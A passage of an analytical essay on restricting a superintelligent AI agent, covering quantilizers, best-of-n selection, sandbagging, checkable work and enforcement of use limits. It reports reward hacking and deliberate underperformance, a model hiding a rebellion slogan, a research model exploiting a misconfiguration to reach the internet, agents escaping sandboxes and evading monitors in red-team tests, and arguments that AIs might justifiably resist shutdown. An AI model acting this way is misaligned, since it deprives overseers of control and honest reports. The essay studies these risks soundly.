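Adding this up over all harmful actions shows that their total probability also grows by a factor of at most 1/q, however bad the ranking is, even if somebody designed it to put the harmful actions first. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected value on the agent's own estimates. Since no action can have a probability above γ(a)/q, the best any rule can do is what a quantilizer does, which is to give that much to the top action, then to the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

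Suppose one ordinary action in a million is disastrous and q is 1%. The chance of disaster is then at most one in 10,000 per decision, but an agent that works for weeks may make 10,000 decisions. Over that many, the bounds add up to 1, so they no longer limit the risk. If each decision carried the full one-in-10,000 risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

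Plans with several steps are riskier. With q at 1%, two draws can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as before, and ten draws can make a particular sequence 10^20 times as likely. Each action might look ordinary even if the sequence is part of an escape. The laboratory could keep the factor at 100 by having the agent choose an entire project in one draw, but it would then need a trustworthy distribution of entire projects.

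MIRI acknowledged that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, but argued that they are less likely than satisficers to hand their decisions to a maximiser. If such delegation has a very low probability under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely do it. This assumption was safer in 2015 than it is now that people hand work to AI agents every day.

Ordinary actions can also have large effects, good and bad, that the ranking doesn't capture. Suppose 1% of these actions each do 100 units of hidden harm and another 1% each do 100 units of hidden good. The harm and good cancel out on average across the base distribution, but a quantilizer with q at 1% might draw only from the harmful group. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee weakens as the possible hidden good increases, and disappears if that good is unlimited.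 If both hidden harm and hidden good are unlimited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

Carey also tested the idea on three small games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and when trained with a standard learning algorithm, it leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of the same play, they did somewhat worse in two games and substantially better only in the hopping game, with q at 1%. The theory's guarantee applied only to a pinball game, one of the two where imitation did better. These are weak results, though the quantilizers were trained networks that only approximated the rule.

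### What superhuman work would cost

A quantilizer can make a plan, harmful or brilliant, at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Suppose the laboratory wants a plan so good that the base distribution would produce it once in a billion tries, while the chance of harm is still one in a million.

| q | Highest possible chance of the brilliant plan | Upper bound on the chance of harm |
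|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | No guarantee |
| 1 in a billion | Near certainty | No guarantee |

To make the brilliant plan likely, the laboratory has to set q at about one in a billion, which is far too small to guarantee any protection. If harmful plans rank no higher than others on average, the chance of choosing one still stays at one in a million for any q. But it would be rash to assume this, because seizing money or computers helps with almost any goal and could give a harmful plan a high rank.

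Quantilizing works much better when good plans are more common than harmful ones. If the base distribution produces a good enough plan once in 1,000 tries and a harmful one once in a billion, setting q at one in 1,000 can make the good plan likely while keeping the chance of harm to no more than one in a million. So quantilizing suits jobs where an excellent human answer is enough, but it is a poor way to get work that no human could have produced, which is the main reason to want a superintelligent agent.

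*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, makes a similar argument and adds that the method takes a lot of computation. The simplest quantilizer draws about 1/q samples and keeps the best, but the strength of the selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. For the brilliant plan, the laboratory would have to draw and rank about a billion samples.

### Choosing the best of n answers

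Developers already use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers, a program scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If each sample has probability γ(a) of being a particular answer a, the chance that a appears among the n answers is at most nγ(a), so the chance that it is selected is also at most nγ(a). Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q at 1%.

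Researchers usually measure the effect of selection by its KL divergence from the original model. This is the average, over the answers users actually get, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n, the standard formula is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is best read as an upper bound; *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves several bounds of this kind. For n = 100 it is about 3.6, equivalent to a typical factor of about 37.

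Divergence is a poor guide to rare disasters because it is an average. Raising the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, while keeping the other answers in the same proportions to each other, adds only about 0.08 to the divergence. A quantilizer would permit that change only if q were one in 10,000 or smaller. Limiting divergence therefore protects much less against rare harms than limiting how much more likely any single answer can become.

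### When a higher score means worse work

The theorem laboratory scores answers with a proof checker, which is one of the most reliable scoring methods. But suppose one sample in a million exploits a bug in the checker, while only one in a billion is a valid proof. The checker would then accept about a thousand false proofs for every valid one, and drawing more samples would not improve the ratio.

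Most work has no checker, so developers often use a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Selecting hard for a high score eventually favours answers that the model rates too highly, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in GPT-3 models. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's labels for pairs of answers. They then selected answers with the smaller models and checked how the larger one scored them.

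The larger model's score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain from best-of-n selection was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. This peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that value, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

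These models are very old now, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, and gives an algorithm for finding where to stop. Beyond the peak, people lose nothing by asking for less, because searching less hard gives them better answers.

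The location of the peak depends on how much the scorer has learned. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. A policy model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the stronger model did not exploit the scorer sooner. This is mildly reassuring, but we can infer little about a superintelligent agent from a fivefold difference in size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the divergence a reward model can support grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it. Doubling that divergence would therefore require roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Their formula fitted well when a scorer with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, but for superhuman work there may be nobody who can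 make the comparisons accurately.

The result also depends on how rare the scorer's huge errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied training that rewards a high score and penalises divergence from the starting model. If huge errors are very rare (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the penalty can lead to arbitrarily good results. If they are less rare ("heavy-tailed"), a model can get an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than it was at the start. It does this by giving a few wildly overrated answers and otherwise behaving as before, which adds very little divergence. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for a failure to improve, though an overrated answer could also be harmful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warned that future ones might not be.

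Several methods from 2026 are meant to make optimisation milder. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers before choosing the best of n, on the grounds that reward models are least reliable there. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the directions in which training can change a model, which delayed the model's use of shortcuts in mathematics. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the score during training, using a language model to find bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and write penalties for them. This allowed longer training with better results in clinical counselling and creative writing.

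All three deal with models that find a scorer's mistakes by accident. The first would also penalise a brilliant answer for being unusual, the same trade-off as with a quantilizer. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested language models in simple grid-based environments, suggests that reward hacking is a structural result of capable models optimising imperfect measures. If so, better training methods may postpone it without removing it.

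### Where the candidates come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. But limiting the search this way helps only if the candidates come from a source that is not pursuing a hidden aim.

A superintelligent agent with a hidden aim might put the same flaw in every turbine design it submits. The base probability of harm would then be close to 100% instead of one in a million, and no choice of q would bring it down. Testing a sample of the designs beforehand might not help, because an adversary has good reason to behave until the testing is over. Telling the agent that a mediocre design will do is no better, because it can still search as hard as it likes for ways to serve its own aims.

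A more trustworthy source might be a model that predicts what people would write. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting such a model with a description of a good and capable person, then drawing many answers and keeping the best. Human plans rarely involve taking over the world, so this is a reasonable start. But drawing more answers makes it more likely that one of them imitates a deceptive AI, a danger close to the one Hubinger and colleagues described for predictors. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws from to the extent that it is more powerful. One reader replied that the fair comparison is with a maximiser, which seems right. But a laboratory that relies on predictions of human plans is mostly avoiding superintelligent agents rather than handling them.

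The quantilizer's bound suggests a way to use an untrusted agent. Because the bound holds for any ranking, the laboratory could collect plans from people or trusted systems, have the agent rank them, and let a separate, simple program draw one at random from the top 1%. If only the ranking leaves the sealed environment, a hostile agent can make a harmful plan at most a hundred times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw from all the plans. The laboratory would get only plans it had already collected, and the agent could still rank useless ones first.

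## Which benefits remain within reach

A superintelligent agent that only picks at random from the best human plans provides little of its potential benefit. The appeal of handling depends on how much superhuman work people could still get from the restricted agent or from someone else.

### What counts as access

Carlsmith uses "access" to mean only being in a position to get a benefit. A totalitarian government that uses superintelligent AI only to stay in power therefore still has access to a cure for a disease it ignores. His 2024 notes give AIs that run 10% slower as an example of a tolerable loss. People will disagree about which losses matter. Someone who mostly wants good advice won't much mind if the limits rule out better video games.

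Carlsmith cares most about transition benefits. These include help with making the next generation of AI safe (or an honest report that nobody knows how to), handling urgent dangers such as other developers' careless systems, and coordinating governments and companies. They also include wise advice about what to do next and whatever science and technology these jobs require, but not a cure for cancer.

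His worry that handling may not last applies especially to a laboratory without these benefits. Its guards may be just good enough for the agent it has now, but sooner or later it will face a stronger agent, its own or somebody else's, and it will need better guards and a better understanding of how such agents behave. If the limits rule out help with either and nobody else can provide it, the laboratory will be no better prepared for the second agent than it was for the first. Advice on containing an agent may be worth nothing once the agent has escaped, whereas a cancer cure that comes five years late is still worth having, though many people will have died waiting.

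He sees a case for aiming first to get the transition benefits from AIs that are not fully superintelligent but are good enough to improve the situation a great deal. That would suit handling well, because the superintelligent agent's limits would then matter less.

### Checking the work and checking where it came from

The theorem laboratory could widen its rule and let the agent do any task whose results people can check. In his notes, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to become justifiably confident in a piece of work. Output-focused checking examines the work itself, for example by measuring how much electricity a solar cell produces. Process-focused checking examines how the work came about. A buyer might trust the cell because the manufacturer has a good record and would face ruinous lawsuits if it lied. An independent auditor's report on the cell is output-focused, but a report from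 an auditor that the manufacturer funds and staffs adds very little.

Most real checks rely partly on the output and partly on who produced it. Carlsmith's closest example of a purely output-focused check is factorisation. If an agent claims that two numbers multiply to give a third, anyone can check by multiplying them, whether the answer came from a friend or a hostile superintelligence. Standard tests of a solar cell work partly because the ordinary companies that make solar cells could not design one that passes every test and still doesn't work, but a superintelligent agent perhaps could.

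The agent might also tamper with the measurements. Carlsmith suggests keeping some measuring devices out of its training and using them to check whether it cheats, though he says it isn't clear what to do if it does. He thinks people could easily rule out the wilder possibilities, such as an AI that secretly replaces cancer patients with healthy-looking puppets.

He is fairly optimistic about ordinary benefits. He suspects that people, with help from AIs they trust, could recognise a cancer cure or solar cell that works and isn't catastrophically harmful. For stranger technology, they could have the agent teach them how to build it and why it works, and then build it themselves. This would be slow, and a less patient rival might skip the teaching.

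### Getting checkable work from an unwilling agent

A laboratory can check whether it has received good work, but an agent that doesn't want to help may never produce any. In *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (2023), Carlsmith considers the hypothesis that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a "not-wildly-superhuman" model to do a task if the model is capable of it and people can check whether it has done it.

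His example comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Suppose a blue banana will appear on a computer's screen only if somebody hacks the computer. The model is able to do this but strongly inclined not to, and its trainers don't know how. According to the hypothesis, the trainers can probably still get the model to do it, because it already has the ability and they can reward the attempts that make the banana appear.

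Shulman's interviewer raised the example of a Manhattan Project spy who could do good physics for years while staying loyal to another country. Shulman replied that nobody was adjusting the spy's brain to make him more helpful each time he accidentally helped, whereas training does roughly that to a model.

The main difficulty, which Greenblatt and colleagues also met with password-locked models, is that trainers have nothing to reward if the model never seriously attempts to hack. One reader of the post compared this to a person avoiding nicotine addiction by never smoking. Trainers can demonstrate tasks they can do themselves, so Carlsmith also states a weaker hypothesis that covers only tasks people can already do. That version is easier to believe, but a laboratory with a superintelligent agent mostly wants work that nobody can demonstrate.

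Defenders of the stronger hypothesis reply that a model takes a risk by failing on purpose. If people know how to do the task, perhaps with help from other AIs, they can retrain the model on demonstrations, which may also change its motives. A model that can't tell what people know might therefore choose to cooperate. Carlsmith notes that this makes the hypothesis depend on what the model believes about its situation as well as on the power of training. By 2024 he was calling this reasoning "a notably shaky and complex form of argument", especially for superintelligent AIs.

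For other tasks, the model can be sure that people have no demonstration. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt imagine a model with a secret slogan that would signal other copies to rebel. People can check a guess at the slogan by showing it to another copy and watching what happens. But the model knows that nobody will guess the slogan, so it can safely keep it secret. The same may be true when people ask a model to report the circumstances in which it would try to seize power.

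Readers of the post also complained that the hypothesis is nearly true by definition if "capable" means that a little fine-tuning would produce the behaviour. One reader suggested instead calling a goal-directed model capable of a task if it would do the task whenever that served its own goals. People could then spend much more on trying to elicit each skill, say 1% of the original training cost. At that rate, eliciting a thousand separate skills would cost ten times as much as the original training. The reader hoped that strong training on ten skills might remove the model's general habit of holding back, making the other 990 attempts unnecessary.

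Another objection was that a very intelligent AI might find it easier to fake a solution than to produce one. Carlsmith's definition of a checkable task excludes tasks with undetectable fakes, so this doesn't contradict the hypothesis. But it does mean the hypothesis could be true and still cover rather few tasks.

If this holds for a reasonable range of tasks, though, that range could grow. AIs that do tasks people can check unaided could help people check harder ones, and so on. Each stage relies on the checks from the stage before, so the early checks have to be very good.

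The hypothesis explicitly excludes wildly superhuman models, so even if it is true, it doesn't settle what people could get from a superintelligent agent. Someone who wants benefits from such an agent is in an easier position than someone who wants to measure what it can do. An evaluator who sees the agent refuse to hack a computer learns very little about how dangerous it is. A laboratory that wants a theorem proved goes without it if the agent refuses, but once a sound check accepts a proof of the right statement, the laboratory has what it wanted, whatever capabilities the agent held back.

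### What happened when a model produced mathematics in bulk

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from an unreleased internal model, which provided a large test of how far checking can keep up with AI-generated research. The public got the theorems without the model, much as customers of the theorem laboratory would. This is evidence about a weaker system, since nobody has established that the model is superintelligent. There is also no sign that it was unwilling to do the work.

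The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results were produced by one fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI also published many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

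Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks corrections to published research, reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that an error had spread between papers and suspected that people would find others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain mistakes, possibly serious ones.

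More than half of the main results were still waiting for people to check them, which is slow work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Some manuscripts were barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. She also asked ChatGPT, which dismissed one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT's verdict is weak evidence, since a chatbot can also be wrong about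 a proof.

OpenAI had done better on a smaller scale. In August, it announced its Astra model's solutions to ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that Lean proofs covered every step of all ten. A theorem laboratory could avoid a backlog by publishing only results that its checker has accepted. It would publish less and lose any good results that it could not translate into Lean.

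A successful Lean check also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper gives the same proof. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thought the Lean code probably contained a solution, and that OpenAI thought its models might have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but people who study the paper won't learn the proof that was verified.

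A proof checker such as Lean can't verify how a proof was produced or who deserves credit for it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland responded that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's publicity for one of the August results seemed to overlook recent human work that had prepared the way for it.

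In late October, OpenAI claimed three more major results but kept one proof private. The 1,147-page proof concerned the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, and a committee of five physicists wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. So even in mathematics, people may wait a long time for a benefit that an AI has apparently already produced. The release is still encouraging for the strategy, because a program can check a large amount of AI-generated mathematics and people can safely ignore whatever it has not checked.

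### Advice, safety research and other hard cases

Most work is harder to check than a proof. If a government asks an agent whether to sign a treaty, it can't find out whether the advice was good until after it has acted, and it will never see what would have happened otherwise. Carlsmith points out that nobody can check a forecast directly before the event, so any trust in it has to rest on the process that produced it. The same applies to research that people would rely on to prevent a takeover, since they can't test it by waiting to see whether one occurs.

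He uses alignment research as an example of work that people may not be able to check. A model might have excellent ideas but prefer not to share them. People could train it to produce ideas that look good to them, but those ideas might not work. Some safety work is much easier to check. In the 2023 post, he mentions finding and fixing security flaws, reporting checkable evidence that a model is misaligned, and helping to build tools for interpreting models' internals. A laboratory might therefore get only part of the transition benefits from its restricted agent and need another source for the rest.

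| Task | What people can check fairly directly | What is harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Whether each formal step is valid | Whether the formal statement is the one they meant |
| Find a security flaw | Whether the attack works on a test copy | Whether the agent kept quiet about a worse flaw |
| Design a solar cell | Output, cost and lifetime in tests | Whether the design hides a fault that the tests miss |
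| Propose a way to make AI safe | Results on present models | Whether it works on a stronger model that knows about it |
| Advise on a treaty | Facts and calculations in the argument | Whether another choice would have turned out better |

For the harder tasks, people need process-focused checking. One approach is to study how a model's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't. In Carlsmith's example, people can check easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones. They train the model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on the hard ones.

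In an early experiment of this kind, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) trained a strong model on the error-prone answers of a much weaker one, which stood in for human supervisors. The strong model generally did better than its supervisor. GPT-4, trained on language tasks by a model about as capable as GPT-2, reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when the training let it disagree confidently with its supervisor. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. These models are now very old, and the strong model may have found the tasks easier because its training data included so much human writing about similar ones. Less such writing would exist for superhuman tasks.

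For agents with their own aims, a bigger problem is that the argument assumes honest behaviour will carry over to problems people can't check. An agent that knows which problems people can check could do those well and cheat on the others, and its answers to the medium physics problems wouldn't reveal the cheating. Carlsmith says this approach needs a separate argument that the agent either can't cheat in this way or wouldn't want to.

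His other suggestions include training an AI to imitate people, reading its written reasoning for signs of its motives, and looking for evidence that rules out the most likely kinds of cheating. He adds that checking an agent's process may not help people elicit the work. Developers can use a failed solar cell as a training signal, but it isn't obvious how to train an agent on the conclusion that its motives look untrustworthy.

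If these methods gave people an AI that answered questions honestly, Carlsmith thinks they would have much of what they need. They could ask the AI whether they would regret a plan if they understood it better, and block any action it said they would regret. But a laboratory with an honest superintelligent adviser would have far more than theorems, and would be close to solving the alignment problem.

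### Giving the remaining work to others

The work the laboratory can't safely give its agent could go to people, to AIs that aren't agents, or to agents only somewhat better than human experts. How much this would cost depends on how much of each job is thinking. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and suppose AI makes the thinking s times faster without changing the rest. The project then takes (1 − f) + f/s as long as before, so it runs faster by a factor of

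1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. The table uses purely illustrative figures, in which weaker AIs speed up thinking by a factor of 10 and superintelligent agents by a factor of 100.

| Share of time spent thinking (f) | Weaker AIs (s = 10) | Superintelligent agents (s = 100) | Limit with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
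| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A new drug that takes ten years to develop, five of them in trials, would take five and a half years with the weaker AIs and just over five with the superintelligent ones. A century's worth of work that is 95% thinking would take 14.5 years with the weaker AIs and about six with the superintelligent ones. Carlsmith makes the general point that superintelligence adds less if experiments and construction are the main obstacles.

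This suggests that the limits reduce the benefits least in areas such as medicine, where trials take years and people can eventually see whether a treatment works. The reduction is probably larger for strategic decisions and theoretical safety research, which depend more on thinking than on waiting for results. Unfortunately, many of the transition benefits come from this kind of work, which is also harder to check.

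The formula makes at least two assumptions that could be wrong. The first is that the weaker AIs can do all the thinking, only more slowly. If a project needs an idea that none of them could have, running them faster won't help. The second is that better thinking doesn't reduce the need for experiments. If a clever design halved the five years of trials, even AIs that think only ten times as fast would speed up the project by a factor of 3.3, much more than instant thinking would with the trials unchanged.

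This second assumption is behind much of the disagreement about what advanced AI could do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Under the formula, that roughly tenfold speed-up is possible only if thinking takes up more than 90% of the time, which doesn't appear to be true in biology. Amodei's prediction makes more sense if AI also designs better experiments, runs them and invents new methods, as he expects.

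Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's large economic effects will take decades, because people and institutions need time to adopt a technology and reorganise around it, especially where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, f is low for most of the benefits people hope for, and a laboratory gives up rather little by restricting a superintelligent agent to proving theorems.

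Amodei's picture is also a weaker objection to handling than it first appears. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which might still fall short of superintelligence in Carlsmith's sense. If so, much of what Amodei hopes for could come from the somewhat-better-than-human agents that Carlsmith would give the remaining work to. People would still have to keep control of millions of them, which is itself a serious problem.

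### Accepting delay

People could also leave some of the benefits for later, while they learn how to use the agent more widely. Waiting makes little sense for projects that weaker AIs can do nearly as fast. If the laboratory spends two years learning to trust its superintelligent agent before it starts the ten-year drug project, it finishes after about seven years, whereas the weaker AIs could have finished in five and a half. For the century of theoretical work, waiting two years and then using the agent for six takes eight years in total, compared with 14.5 without it. The laboratory can also start with the weaker AIs during the two-year wait and bring in the agent later if the evidence improves.

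Delay is least acceptable for the transition benefits, because the laboratory may need them to learn how to use the agent safely at all. Waiting is also hard while competitors are using more of their own agents' capabilities.

### The case for not building the agent

If weaker AIs can provide most of the benefits, perhaps nobody should build a superintelligent agent. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for something like this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposes building powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties that together make an AI hard to control: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. On this view, using a superintelligent agent to prove theorems is an odd compromise, since a specialised theorem prover could do the job with far less risk.

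In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with honest estimates of uncertainty. They hoped it could speed up research and screen an agent's proposed actions by estimating the chance that each would cause harm. If someone can build a superhuman version, it could provide the trusted help that Carlsmith thinks people would need to restrict a superintelligence, though a laboratory that had one would have less reason to want the superintelligence.

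This is a strong argument against setting out to build a superintelligent agent and restrict it, unless a laboratory has a vital job that nothing else could do and whose results it can check. A few such jobs may exist, perhaps in mathematics or computer security, but a laboratory can't assume it will find one.

The argument is weaker against a developer that already has the agent. The developer might have meant to build something less capable and learned only from later tests how far the training had gone. Or it might have expected to trust the agent, then found evidence that it couldn't. A government could also end up responsible for an agent that another company built. Some researchers would also want to study the agent, since experiments on weaker models can't directly show how a superintelligent one behaves.

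Such a developer could still shut the agent down. That would usually be safer than running it, and a developer with no important, checkable work for the agent should probably do so. The developer would then have to decide whether to keep a copy of the agent's parameters, which somebody might steal, or delete them and lose the chance to study the agent.

### What people might owe the agent

Deleting the agent would also be a moral decision if it is a moral patient. In that case, Carlsmith says, nearly everything he discusses raises serious and disturbing moral questions. He describes a future in which a vast number of AIs work for an elite, by default without pay or rights. People confine, watch and alter them, and delete them when convenient. Some might be glad to serve, but others might want freedom and resources of their own. He worries that his work on alignment could help promote a way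 of treating AIs that an enlightened future would regard with horror.

Limits on how an agent is used can make this better or worse. An agent that only proves theorems does less work for other people's benefit than one that does everything, but it may also spend its whole existence sealed off from the world, with its memory wiped between tasks. It is likely to mind more than a well-aligned agent would, since the laboratory restricts it because its aims may differ from the laboratory's. The blue banana example is disturbing on this view because the trainers try to make a model do what it least wants to do, by altering it until it complies. Carlsmith says in a footnote that he sets aside the ethics of doing this to a model that might be a moral patient.

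In the 2024 notes, he is also interested in AIs that live more like citizens or employees. Norms, incentives and their own ethics would constrain them, but they would not have to accept every attempt to shut them down or change their values. This would be fairer to the AIs, but it poorly suits an agent that the laboratory is afraid to release from confinement.

Carlsmith assumes that it is good for people to at least know how to stop AIs from going rogue. He separates this from the question of when people should use that power, and he can imagine cases in which an AI would be justified in resisting. He has put off discussing these issues more fully because losing control seems more urgent and harder to correct, but he admits that the delay "sits uneasy".

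## Who could enforce the limits

If a laboratory that had decided not to build a superintelligent agent changes its mind, outsiders have months to notice, because it still needs researchers, thousands of chips and a long training run. They would have much less warning if a laboratory that had been using such an agent only to prove theorems decided to give it another job. The agent would already be running, and an engineer could connect it to the internet in an afternoon with no change visible from outside the building.

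This argument is untested, because nobody has yet had a superintelligent agent to restrict, but part of it has good support. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that users, researchers, journalists and competitors watch a released AI system and may report what it does. Regulators get no such signals about a system that a company uses only internally.

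Carlsmith argues, in an essay on capability restraint, that a decision not to build is also hard to check, because a country could secretly keep improving its algorithms on chips its rivals had failed to find. The early steps towards building an agent may therefore be as easy to hide as breaking a use limit. The last step is harder to hide because, under present methods, a leading training run needs a very large data centre, while a laboratory can break a use limit with what it already has.

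A use limit can fail because the staff drop it or because the agent gets around it. People well placed to detect one kind of failure may miss the other.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

The closest real example of a use limit involves systems weaker than superintelligence. In September 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company thus stopped using much of what its existing models could do.

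The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During part of that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on October 1. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

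It is encouraging that OpenAI stopped despite strong commercial reasons to continue. But the company decided when the pause began, what counted as using tools and which repairs were good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. During those weeks, anyone relying on the company's announcements could not have known whether the pause was still in force.

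Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If staff had broken the September pause, their colleagues would have been most likely to notice. Detecting a breach by an agent would have depended mainly on OpenAI's monitors, which the reviewers had found agents could sometimes avoid.

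OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Both pauses were responses to particular events, so we can't infer much from them about whether the company would keep a standing promise. Anthropic withdrew such a promise in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, so a company may hold back even without a binding pledge.

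Anthropic publishes its policy, so anyone could see that the pledge had gone. Outsiders would have found it much harder to tell if a company was ignoring a pledge still on its website. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to working with embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. An evaluator who can read an agent's logs might notice that the theorem laboratory has started asking for turbine designs. Embedding evaluators seems to be the most useful of the commitments for enforcing a use limit, but how useful depends on what they may read, whether they may publish what they find, and whether the company can remove them. An agent might also be able to evade the logs they rely on.

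### When the law reaches internal use

The theorem laboratory might never let the public use its agent. That is a sensible precaution, but it also keeps the agent outside laws that apply mainly when a company releases a product. Companies already use models internally for some time before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

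Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. The table summarises their findings and adds the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026.

| Law or agreement | Does it reach internal use? | What do outsiders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Arguably, in many cases | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
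| California's SB 53 | Yes, though a key term is undefined | Confidential quarterly summaries, and incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term and a link to New York | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to release | Code, training data and model weights, if officials ask for them |
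| White House accord | It covers companies' internal controls | The work of an external auditor, with no legal force behind it |

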